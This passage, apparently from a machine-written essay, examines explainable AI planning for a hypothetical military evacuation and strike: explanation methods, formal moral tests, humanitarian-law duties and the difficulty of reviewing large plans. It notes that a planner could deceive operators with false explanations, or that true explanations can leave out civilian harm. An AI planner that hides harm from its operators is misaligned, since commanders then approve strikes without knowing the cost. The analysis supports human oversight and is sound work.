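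These tests involved no people. Chakraborti and colleagues made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the planner's, and assumed that the software has the person's model in PDDL, though no officer's model exists in that form. A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), adds that even with such a model it is hard to account for a person's cognitive abilities and preferences. Several explanations may also be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value equivalent ones differently.

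A more serious problem for ethical scrutiny is that the explanation can leave out harm that the chosen plan would cause. Suppose the operator believes that the road is open and does not know that the strike would cut off the clinic. In the operator's model, driving has a penalty of 4 and the strike plan a penalty of 5, so driving looks better. The software only needs to correct the belief about the road. Once the operator learns that the road is closed, the penalty for driving rises to 11, the strike plan becomes the best in the operator's model, and the explanation is complete. It does not mention the clinic, because learning about the clinic would not make the strike look any better.

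Chakraborti and colleagues also define a more robust explanation, one that remains valid whatever else the person later learns about the planner's model. Even this explanation would leave out the clinic, because the strike plan's full penalty of 9 is still lower than 11. They note that a planner could deceive people if its designers allowed it to give false explanations. In the evacuation, the explanation is entirely true, but the operator still approves the strike without knowing about the patients.

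The corrections also go only one way, from the planner's model to the person's. If engineers opened the road this morning and nobody updated the model, the software would correct an operator who rightly believed it was open. If an analyst had believed that the building in Minab was a school while the model listed it as a military facility, software of this kind would have corrected the analyst. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow for further dialogue in which the person gets the planner's model changed, and *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) suggests that changing the system's model could produce explanations people can act on. A sensible interface would ask the operator about each difference ("The model lists the road as closed. Is that right?").

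According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, an explanation has to bring both sides to agree that the plan was the best decision available. That goal suits a household robot, but an officer who has to approve a strike should be free to understand the plan completely and still reject it. Krarup and colleagues accept this as one way their process can end.

### What the force would have to give up

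Rebecca Eifler and her colleagues explain why an alternative was not chosen by showing the trade-off it would involve. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), the user lists properties that a plan either has or lacks. The software then finds the sets of properties that no plan can combine. It keeps only the minimal conflicts, those that would disappear if the user gave up any one property in the set.

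Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks with little fuel, five packages and eleven desirable plan properties. If the user asks why the plan does not avoid a certain road, the answer is that avoiding it would prevent the same truck from delivering both of two particular packages. This answer covers all possible plans, whereas Krarup and colleagues' method shows one alternative plan.

For the evacuation, suppose the eight-hour limit is fixed and the commander would also like the civilians to arrive within six hours, the crew risk to be no higher than 1, and the clinic to keep its power. There are two minimal conflicts:

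- clinic keeps its power, arrival within six hours
- clinic keeps its power, crew risk no higher than 1

To keep the clinic's power on, the commander has to give up both the early arrival and the low crew risk. This answer needs no weights, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can say whether the clinic's electricity is worth five hours or seven. Eifler and Hoffmann assume that users often cannot put numbers on their preferences, and leave the choice to them. The commander sees which aims would be lost under each option and decides which loss is acceptable.

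The method works only for properties that somebody has listed. It also reduces matters of degree to yes or no, so a plan that is one minute late counts the same as one that is two hours late.

Eifler and Hoffmann tried their tool on six planning researchers, who had to find a delivery plan with as many valuable properties as possible. The three who could ask questions all scored 9 out of 14, while two of the others averaged 8.5 and the third gave up early. Six colleagues from the same research group are too few to show much.

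*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of whether a conversational interface helps. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts among those goals. All of them received explanations of the conflicts, but one group chose from fixed question templates, while the other could type questions in ordinary language, which a language model translated for the explanation software. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful, but its plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 against 20.5 for the template group.

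The language model correctly identified the type and subject of 91 out of 100 questions checked. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, is small and far weaker than today's best, so current systems would probably make fewer mistakes. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the explanations were correct, and their accuracy would matter more when planning a strike than when planning a family's afternoon.

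### Alternatives that nobody asks about

In a pilot for the same study, people often struggled to think of questions, and the questions they asked were not very varied. All the methods that start from a foil have this weakness. An operator who never thinks to ask about the road will get no explanation of why the planner rejected it. Experience may help, since a logistics officer will think of more routes than a newcomer, but people under time pressure are likely to ask about the alternatives they already know.

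The planning model also limits which questions an operator can ask. Krarup and colleagues' method requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary. If the town has a ferry that is missing from the model, an operator who thinks of it can't ask the planner "why not go by sea?". The software should at least record the question and report that the model has no sea route, so that the operator doesn't mistake a gap in the model for a reason against the ferry.

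Fouilhé and colleagues responded to the pilot by having a language model suggest one to three questions after each plan. Participants took almost 62% of their questions from these suggestions. The suggestions make it easier to start asking questions, but whoever designs them strongly influences which alternatives people consider. Users often picked the question of whether they could achieve any more goals while keeping the ones they had. A military version could suggest the question "Is there a plan without this?" for every side effect that harms someone. For the clinic, the software would forbid the loss of power and run the planner again, and the operator would see the road plan without having to think of it.

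## Testing a plan against moral principles and the law of war

Asking for a plan that keeps the clinic's power on shows whether the force can avoid that one harm, but other moral questions remain. Some acts may be wrong whatever they achieve, and many people think it matters whether a plan uses a harm as a means or merely accepts it as a side effect. Software can check these principles because a plan lists its actions and their postconditions, but someone must first mark which actions and facts are good or bad.

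### Moral principles as checks on a plan

Early research on machine ethics mostly judged single actions. That works badly for plans, because a step that looks harmful by itself may make a much greater good possible later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to judge whole plans. It adds a function $u$ to the planning model. This function gives every action and every fact a number that is negative if the action or fact is bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. A state's value is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. An action's value is independent of its effects, so a modeller can mark lying as bad even if only good comes of it.

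Take a plan with actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ that ends in state $s_n$. Under the rule against intrinsically wrong acts (deontology), the plan is permissible if it contains no bad action:

$$u(a_i) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Under the utilitarian test, no reachable state may be better than the one in which the plan ends:

$$u(s_n) \geq u(s') \quad \text{for every reachable state } s'$$

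The do-no-harm test checks whether the plan causes any bad fact that holds at the end. If the force could have avoided that harm by skipping one or more of the plan's actions, the plan caused it and fails the test. Doing nothing always passes. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a plan fails if any alternative would have prevented a harm that holds at the end.

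The principle of double effect, which goes back to the Middle Ages, allows some harm as long as it is not the point of the plan or a means to it. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan has to meet five conditions:

1. It contains no intrinsically bad action.
2. At least one of its goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
4. No harm is a means to a goal.
5. The final state has a value above zero.

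To check the fourth condition, the software deletes the harmful postcondition from one or more actions, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the plan again. If a goal now fails, the harm was a means to that goal.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the tests with two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the tram's path. Many people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, and the double-effect test gives the same results. If the man on the side track survived, the five would still live, so his death is not a means of saving them. In the footbridge model, the five live only because the man pushed onto the track dies, so his death is a means of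 saving them.

### The tests applied to the radar strike

Suppose the modeller assigns 10 to the civilians' arrival at the port, −4 to the clinic's loss of power, and zero to everything else, including the strike itself. The strike plan then ends in a state worth 6, the road plan in one worth 10, and doing nothing in one worth 0. The formalism measures time in steps rather than hours, so the deadline only limits which end states the force can reach.

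| Test | Strike and fly, eight-hour limit | Strike and fly, six-hour limit | Clear and drive, eight-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrinsically wrong act | passes | passes | passes |
| Utilitarian | fails | passes | passes |
| Do-no-harm | fails | fails | passes |
| Double effect | passes | passes | passes |

The strike passes the first test only because the modeller gave it a value of zero. A modeller who thought all missile strikes wrong would enter −1, and the plan would fail the test. This test is most useful for acts that people have already agreed to ban, such as painting a red cross on a strike aircraft.

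When the clinic's power carried the same penalty of 4, the planner preferred the strike. The utilitarian result differs because the planner also counted hours and crew risk, which have no moral value in this version of the model. If the modeller thinks danger to the crews matters morally, the model has to include it as a fact with its own value.

With six hours available, every option that passes the do-no-harm test leaves the civilians in the town. If their staying there also counts as a harm, no option passes the Asimov rule. The strike cuts off the clinic, a harm that doing nothing would avoid, while doing nothing abandons civilians whom the strike would save.

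It is more worrying that the strike satisfies double effect, because with eight hours available there is a road plan that harms nobody. The fifth condition only requires the good to outweigh the bad, and 10 outweighs 4. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, and accept some disadvantage to themselves in doing so. That would favour the road, despite the four hours and the higher risk to the crews. A modeller could add Walzer's condition by having the planner search for a less harmful plan first.

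All four tests depend on the values somebody entered, and the strike would pass all four if nobody had listed the clinic's loss of power. The last three tests count only harm that remains in the final state. A plan that cut the clinic's power for two hours and restored it before the end would pass the do-no-harm test, although a patient on a ventilator could die during the outage. To account for such harm, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

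### How hard the tests are to compute

Checking for intrinsically wrong acts is quick because the software only has to read through the plan once. The do-no-harm test is much harder. Suppose a plan contains two strikes, either of which would cut the clinic's power. If one is skipped, the other still cuts the power, so checking the actions one at a time would clear both. The software therefore has to check combinations of actions, and the number of combinations doubles with each added action, reaching more than a billion for a plan with 30 actions.

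Lindner and colleagues proved that the do-no-harm and double-effect tests are co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a method that was fast in every case would also provide fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. The utilitarian and Asimov tests are PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, because the software has to confirm that no better plan exists. These are worst-case results, and an evacuation plan with two actions is easy to check. For a large plan, though, a staff may have to accept an approximate moral verdict, and the display should label it as approximate.

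### When one substation powers both the radar and the clinic

In the original example, the missile hits the radar. Now suppose that it hits a substation that supplies both the radar and the clinic. The radar goes off, the aircraft flies, and the patients lose power. Whether their loss of power is a means or a side effect depends on how the modeller describes the same explosion:

| How the modeller writes the strike | Fact marked as harmful | Does the flight work without that fact? | Double effect |
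|---|---|---|---|
| It turns off the radar and the clinic, as two separate facts | clinic without power | yes | passes |
| It causes one fact, "district without power", which the flight requires | district without power | no | fails |
| It disables the substation, which turns off the radar and the clinic | clinic without power | yes | passes |
| It disables the substation, which turns off the radar and the clinic | substation disabled | no | fails |

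Each of these is a plausible way to write the model. The second is coarse, but a planner covering a whole province might well track power by district. In the fourth, the modeller assigns the harm to the substation because civilians depend on it.

Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem. Philippa Foot raised it in a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, with the case of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him. The people trapped inside have dynamite. They might say that they intend only to blow him out of the way and merely foresee that he will die. Foot thought that blowing him up and killing him were far too close for that excuse to work.

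Always using the most detailed description gives a sensible answer for the substation, since the force would be glad if the clinic's lights stayed on, but not for the footbridge. Lindner and colleagues' model has a single fact, "man dead on the track". If a modeller splits it into "man on the track" and "man dead", the software can delete the death and leave the man on the track. The five still survive, so the death becomes a side effect and the push meets the fourth condition. (It would still fail the first, because they marked pushing as bad.) The more detailed model is more accurate, yet it gives the answer that most people reject.

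In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed asking whether a plan needs to involve the victims, rather than whether it needs them to be harmed. Software could approximate this test by deleting an action's effects on a particular person and checking whether the plan still works. The plan uses the man on the bridge because the five die if nothing happens to him, whereas the aircraft still flies if nothing happens to the patients. The modeller would have to record whom each fact affects, which "district without power" does not specify. In *Felix Lindner Publications*, Lindner summarises a related attempt with Martin Bentzen to formalise Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. It is based on how actions affect people, and Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that it fails on one of Kant's own cases.

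A more modest safeguard is to run the test on several versions of the model and tell the operator when the verdicts differ. Designers may not like this, because in Lindner and Hanna Stellmach's 2018 pilot study of 80 participants, people who did not know the dilemma blamed a robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty. But the operator is still better off knowing that the verdict depends on how the model is worded.

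### Explaining a moral verdict

A commander who wants to repair a plan needs to know why it failed a test. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) combines the moral tests with the method of forcing a foil into the plan and replanning. In its example, taken from the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot is trying to get Frank to exercise and can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if he stays unhealthy. A reviewer of the plan to lie chooses the rule against wrong acts as the test and suggests begging instead. The software replans and reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the second is permissible because begging is not bad.

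*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends this work with software that can list everything that has to change in a plan. If a plan contains two bad actions and either is enough to make it fail, a user who heard about only one would remove it and find that the plan still failed. The user asks a question that suggests a change and picks a principle, and the planner looks for a plan that satisfies both. If there is none, the software drops the principle, produces a plan with the suggested change, and explains what is wrong with that plan.

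In the evacuation, an operator could ask "why strike rather than drive?" under the do-no-harm principle. With eight hours available, the answer would be that striking is impermissible because it causes the clinic to lose power, and that driving is permissible because it causes no harm.

Under the simpler 2022 version of do-no-harm, a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This is much faster to check than the 2019 version, but the two can disagree. Suppose a storm has already cut off the clinic and nobody is going to repair the line. The strike passes the 2019 test because skipping it would not help the patients, but it fails the 2022 test because the outage is one of its effects and still holds at the end. An interface that displays "do-no-harm: failed" should also make available the definition it used.

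Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 people recruited online and analysed the responses of 245, after excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with a reason based on one of three principles. Half the versions also explained the verdict on the alternative. Setting aside their own views, participants then predicted what the same robot would conclude about the footbridge problem.

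People who had read the utilitarian reason were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man than people who had read either of the other reasons ($p < 0.0001$ in each comparison). Both the deontological and the utilitarian robot had approved of pulling the lever, so participants could not have based this expectation on the verdict alone.

Explaining the alternative as well had no statistically significant effect (the two closest results were $p = 0.065$ and $p = 0.07$). Krarup and colleagues write in their introduction that contrastive explanations are more effective in some circumstances, but their data do not establish this. They suggest that people may have worked out the explanation of the alternative for themselves. This is plausible when the choice is between pulling a lever and leaving it alone, but less so when a plan has hundreds of alternatives.

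Every group received an explanation, so the study shows that different reasons lead to different predictions, but not how much an explanation adds to a verdict alone. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results, though the main effect is probably large enough to remain after correcting for this. Finally, people could learn to predict perfectly what a utilitarian robot will do without getting better at judging whether it should do it.

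### Drafting ethical rules with a language model

Somebody has to write the values and rules that these tests need, and this takes a lot of work. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype in which a language model does the first draft. It takes the user through four pages:

1. The user uploads the planning model and names principles such as beneficence or privacy. The language model proposes rules for that situation.
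2. The user edits the rules, reads the language model's reason for each, and rates the ethical features involved from 1 to 5.
3. The language model turns the rules into code in an extension of PDDL, which the user checks against the text.
4. A classical planner produces one plan with the rules and another without them, side by side.

The last page is a good idea because it shows what the ethical rules changed. If the two plans are identical, either the original plan was already acceptable or the rules are not working, and the operator should find out which.

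The software converts the rules into action costs, so a plan can break even a rule with the top rating of 5 if doing so reduces costs enough elsewhere. This is appropriate in one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, where a car may take an unauthorised shortcut if its passenger urgently needs a hospital, but a ban on attacking hospitals has to be a hard constraint.

In an earlier evaluation of the method using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity of meaning, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases. Today's best models far surpass that one, so the failure rate would presumably be lower now. The similarity score is a weak measure because it may rate sentences as close when they share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "strike only if the area is clear" and "strike even if the area is not clear". Zhong and colleagues report no user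 study. They also acknowledge that users need to read PDDL, which most of the experts they have in mind cannot do.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

A plan that passes a moral test may still be illegal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises three duties that apply to every attack under international humanitarian law. The attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality), and must take feasible precautions beforehand. These duties appear in Articles 48, 51 and 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so its duties fall on the staff and the commander, whatever software they use.

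| Duty | What the planning model can contain | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | precondition: the target is a military objective, with the source and date of the last check | whether the target really is one |
| Proportionality | postconditions: expected deaths, injuries and damage | whether that harm is excessive |
| Precaution | preconditions: area checked, warning given; a search for less harmful plans | whether a check or an alternative is feasible |

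Distinction is harder to encode than it looks, because the treaty defines a military objective by what an object contributes to military action and what advantage its destruction offers at the time. A substation may qualify because it powers an air-defence radar, and stop qualifying when the radar moves away. A yes-or-no precondition records somebody's conclusion about whether the target qualifies, and as the Minab strike showed, that conclusion can be years out of date.

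Under Article 51, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The model's postconditions can describe some of that harm. Because the rule concerns expected harm, the postconditions should include probabilities, which Lindner and colleagues' tests leave out. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) covers moral planning with uncertain outcomes.

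The military advantage side of the comparison is harder to assess. In the double-effect test, all the good in the radar strike came from the civilians reaching the port. Rescuing civilians is not obviously a military advantage, so a lawyer might exclude that 10 and ask what disabling the radar is worth to the force. The difference between a means and a side effect matters much less here. If the substation is a lawful target, the foreseeable harm to the patients counts however the modeller divided the facts. Lawyers disagree, though, about how far down a chain of indirect effects to look.

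A planner can easily enforce a numerical limit. For example, every strike could have the precondition that expected civilian deaths are below five. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets, sets thresholds for acceptable civilian harm using a limit from U.S. military practice called the non-combatant casualty value. But a fixed limit is the same for every target, and four deaths may be excessive for a target of little importance. According to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), judging proportionality means weighing the threat against the risks of the response in the current situation, which will usually involve some human control.

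Planning software can probably help most with precautions. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Staff can look for a less harmful option by replanning without the clinic's loss of power, which also leaves a record of the search. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, so the condition "target is a military objective" has to hold in the model throughout the strike, and somebody has to keep checking it. The software cannot determine whether four extra hours on the road are feasible with an enemy force approaching.

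### Arkin's responsibility advisor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes an early attempt at the Georgia Institute of Technology to show these duties to an operator. It presents a "responsibility advisor" for armed robots that can fire without a person approving each shot. The robot follows prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from the rules of engagement for the mission. It may fire only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it.

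Before a mission, the advisor checks whether the user is authorised and when they were last trained. The user selects a mission, then accepts each obligation in turn after reading it and related cases from the news. The user then sees any prohibitions that have changed since their training and types their name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues want the explanations to cover why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants, and how it will determine a proportionate response.

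Arkin and colleagues deliberately make it harder to force the robot to fire than to stop it. An operator can stop it from firing at once, without giving a reason. Making it fire against a prohibition would take two people with separate codes, who would first have to read an explanation of each rule they were breaking. The system would then report the override to U.S. military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wiser to leave out the option of forcing the robot to fire.

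Two scenarios were used to test a partial version of the advisor. One recreated a 2006 incident in which U.S. forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed both an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other was based on video of a helicopter crew who were told to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the relevant duties towards prisoners and the wounded. An experimenter played the user in both. The tests showed that the advisor displayed the right text, but left its effect on operators' actions to later experiments. An operator who has to accept twenty obligations one after another may well stop reading them.

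### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School build legal and ethical limits into a robot's mission order. They write the mission as a chart of goals, each of which can end in success, in failure, or because the robot detects that continuing would break a constraint. The third outcome has its own next step. In the evacuation, if the strike fails because the missile malfunctions, the next step might be to fire another, but if civilians appear beside the radar, it might be to consult the commander.

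Before the mission, their software translates the chart into formal logic and determines whether the vehicles can achieve the goals, whether any path through the chart would breach a constraint, and whether at least one path could succeed. Commanders can understand the same chart, which resembles the orders they already give to crews.

An earlier report, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), applied the approach to four naval scenarios, ranging from recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard to an attack on pirates. In the hardest one, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off the electronic signals of a warship. A swarm of robots that reacts immediately attacks the ship, which is a war crime. The attack does not happen if the orders require a person to confirm the identification first. The report also proposes four levels of qualification for robots,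 similar to the way sailors qualify for their duties. DARPA (2024) has since awarded seven contracts for measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it.

The formal proof covers less than it may seem to. Brutzman and colleagues state that the preconditions and postconditions of goals are implicit in their model, and that developers and commanders need separate text and diagrams to describe them. The software therefore cannot work out that a strike would cut off a clinic. The proof also assumes that the robot can recognise an imminent breach. It shows that the robot will turn back if it notices the civilians, but noticing them may be the hardest part of its task.

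### Objections to writing law into software

Any system that applies rules has the problem of recognising when they apply, and Brutzman and colleagues concede that their framework leaves this to the vehicle. They propose recording which constraints each vehicle can recognise and assigning missions accordingly. This helps only if the vehicles are tested in conditions similar to those on the battlefield.

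Another objection is that "excessive" and "feasible" were never meant to be applied mechanically. The usual reply is to encode only the clear prohibitions and leave everything else to a person. Arkin and colleagues' design is similarly cautious, since without the override to fire, the robot can err only by holding back. This division of labour is reasonable for an armed robot. With planning software, however, a commander who sees that a plan violates none of the encoded rules may take this as legal clearance, although the software never considered proportionality.

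The people who translate the law into constraints may also do it badly. Arkin and colleagues accept this, and note that badly worded rules of engagement have already contributed to unlawful acts and to the needless deaths of soldiers. They want thorough testing, and they want the people who write and translate the rules to take responsibility for them. Soldiers can misread orders too, but they may question an absurd one, while software will repeat the same mistake on every mission until somebody finds it.

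Finally, it may be wrong to follow the rules in some emergencies. Arkin and colleagues would leave it to people to decide whether to set the rules of engagement aside. They reject one writer's assumption that machines would sometimes do this.

The best argument for encoding at least some of the law is that people can inspect the result. A legal adviser can, for example, read the line "target authorised" and object that it should say "target verified today". Andreas Matthias doubts that anyone can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, but he accepts that people can check and correct a system's facts and rules when they are stored as symbols. For this reason, Arkin and colleagues kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the ethical parts of their design and allowed no learned changes during a mission.

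## Why explanations fail as plans grow

The evacuation plan has two actions, so an operator can read everything about it in a minute. A plan for an Army division can have several hundred, and explanations that work for the evacuation may then fail in any of four ways:

- The explanation is too long to read.
- The software cannot compute it in the time available.
- It is true of each action but leaves out something about the plan as a whole, such as a harm that two actions cause together.
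- It describes a version of the plan that the staff have since changed.

A faster computer would reduce only the computing time. It might make outdated explanations more common, because a staff that can replan in seconds will probably change the plan more often.

Research on explainable AI has mostly focused on single decisions, such as how a program classified a picture. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a position paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that sequences of decisions need a fuller explanation. For a single decision, software can report which inputs had the most influence. If it did the same for the radar strike, an operator might learn that the radar's status mattered, but not how the strike helps get the civilians to the port, or what the force expects to do about the clinic afterwards. Baier and colleagues also point out that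 a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is hard even to present, let alone explain.

### Links, pairs and branches

Suppose a plan has 200 actions with three preconditions each. It can then have up to 600 causal links between actions, one for each precondition that an earlier action supplies. These links show only how actions help each other. To find out whether any action interferes with another, someone has to compare every pair:

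$$\frac{200 \times 199}{2} = 19{,}900$$

At ten seconds a pair, this would take a person 55 hours. Some problems arise only when three actions coincide, and the number of possible groups of three grows faster still:

| Actions | Causal links, at three preconditions each | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | up to 60 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 200 | up to 600 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |
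| 500 | up to 1,500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 |

Software can check the pairs quickly, but somebody still has to decide which few of the 19,900 results an operator should see.

Contingencies add branches to a plan. If the road may or may not be mined and the staff want a response to each case, the plan splits into two branches. Ten independent yes-or-no contingencies give up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ branches. An operator who approves the plan approves every branch, perhaps including one that cuts off the clinic in circumstances the operator never read about.

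### An Army plan with 500 actions

A realistic military plan can contain hundreds of actions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which the U.S. Army began funding in the late 1990s. In a division, three or four staff officers typically spend two to eight hours turning a commander's sketch into a detailed plan for about 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. CADET starts from the same sketch, which contains two to twenty high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop of the time, it produced a plan of up to 500 actions, with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses.

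To compare CADET with human planners, Kott and colleagues used five brigade operations that Army staffs had already planned by hand. A retired officer lightly edited CADET's plans, changing at most 2–3% of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving officers, then graded all the plans without knowing their origin. To disguise some of the plans, the experimenters added spelling mistakes to computer plans and tidied up human ones. A grade of 5 out of 10 meant typical of current practice.

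| | CADET with light editing | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade, all plans | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean grade, plans without a disguise | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Person-hours per plan | about 0.4 | about 16 |

The overall difference in grades was not statistically significant. But each judge graded only four plans and the standard deviation was about 2, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a full point. The time saving is much clearer, even though the 16 hours are an estimate and the 0.4 hours exclude entering the sketch. In a separate experiment with two teams of eight officers, the team with CADET and other decision aids also finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality.

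Software has since outperformed human planners on some tasks. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a 2025 U.S. Air Force experiment called DASH 3, 97% of the best AI tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The tool produced them in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their options were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover such scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

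Faster planning gives people more to review. In the previous experiment, DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer spending one minute on each solution from a single company would need more than 100 hours. The solutions do need review, because not all the AI-generated plans in that experiment would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025).

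CADET's users had trouble reading its plans. The tool displayed them as a synchronization matrix, a large table with time along the top and functions such as logistics and intelligence down the side. Staffs routinely use such tables, but Kott and colleagues suspect that they work as shorthand for one's own reasoning and much less well for presenting someone else's. CADET's tables were also unusually detailed, which some judges strongly disliked, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on the detail.

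Kott and colleagues also avoided an explicit model of states and actions, arguing that such models become too large and too hard to build for realistic problems. They instead used rules that expand each task into smaller ones. Users could watch a task expand, but because postconditions were not listed, software could not trace causal links from a strike to a flight. The size of the plan made explanations more necessary, but it also led the developers to give up the model that such explanations depend on.

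### Timing, shared equipment, chance and other units

*Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (2019) deals with models in which an action's preconditions and effects can depend on what other agents do at the same moment. If two medics lift a stretcher together, the patient rises, but if only one lifts, the patient falls off. An explanation of one medic's action therefore has to include the other's. With six units that can each do one of four things, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations of actions to consider at every step.

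Actions that share equipment can affect each other's timing even when they have no causal link. Suppose the force has one bulldozer, and another unit is using it to dig shelters until hour four. The road then cannot open before hour nine, so the road plan misses the eight-hour deadline. An operator who asks "why not drive?" needs to be told about the shelters, although digging them neither helps nor undoes anything in the evacuation. In a larger plan, explaining one start time may require describing the schedules of several units. Kott and colleagues add that whether a unit arrives a few minutes before or after the enemy can change what it has to do, and therefore its route, losses and fuel use.

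Small risks also add up. If a plan has 200 actions, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and all of them have to succeed, the chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

An officer who asked about each of the plan's 200 actions would hear that each one was almost certain to work. Every answer would be correct, even though the plan as a whole would probably fail.

The enemy's choices are another source of uncertainty. CADET plans only an action, a likely enemy reaction and a counteraction. If a unit has to pass through another's lines, for example, the tool assumes that enemy artillery will fire on it and schedules return fire. Kott and colleagues found that planning further steps added detail without making the plan more useful. CADET also does not search through alternative moves at each point. This keeps the plan shorter, but an operator cannot see what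 would happen if the enemy did something else.

Units that plan separately can fail even when each has a good plan. *From Abstractions to Grounded Languages for Robust Coordination of Task Planning Robots* (2019) examines tasks that have two workable plans but fail if the agents choose different ones. For example, a civilian convoy and its escort might both be able to reach the port by either the north or the south road. If the convoy goes north and the escort goes south, the civilians travel without protection, even though each unit can give a good reason for its route.

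### Harm from a combination of actions

Suppose a town's clinic runs on grid power and has a backup generator. One part of the military staff wants to strike a substation, and another wants to take the town's diesel for military vehicles.

| What the force does | Grid power | Generator fuel | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes the substation | no | yes | has power |
| Takes the diesel | yes | no | has power |
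| Does both | no | no | no power |

Suppose a plan includes a strike that cuts a clinic's grid power and a step that takes the diesel for its generator. Reviewers who consider each action separately may reasonably approve both, since the generator can keep the clinic running after the strike and the grid can power it without the diesel. Together, the two actions leave the patients without power.

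A planner can detect this harm if one model includes both actions and the clinic's two sources of power, and somebody asks about the clinic's state at the end of the plan. If the air staff and the logistics staff use separate models, neither model will show it. A reviewer who checked the actions in pairs would find it, but might need to consider three actions together if the clinic also had batteries.

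Harm can also accumulate without any interaction between the actions. If every strike must have fewer than five expected civilian deaths, a plan with 40 strikes at three expected deaths each stays within the limit, although the expected total is 120 deaths. A modeller could add a limit on the total, but somebody would have to choose the number. The legal rule on proportionality concerns the harm expected from an attack, so it is not obvious how it applies to a whole campaign.

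Hathaway, Khan and Revkin (2025), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, distinguish the "reverberating effects" of one or a few strikes from the "cumulative harm" of many attacks over time, and argue that targeting decisions should consider both. The U.S. Defense Department's Law of War Manual is narrower. It counts a hospital's loss of power after a strike on the power plant that supplies it, but excludes remote harms such as job losses after the destruction of a tank factory, because these are hard to predict.

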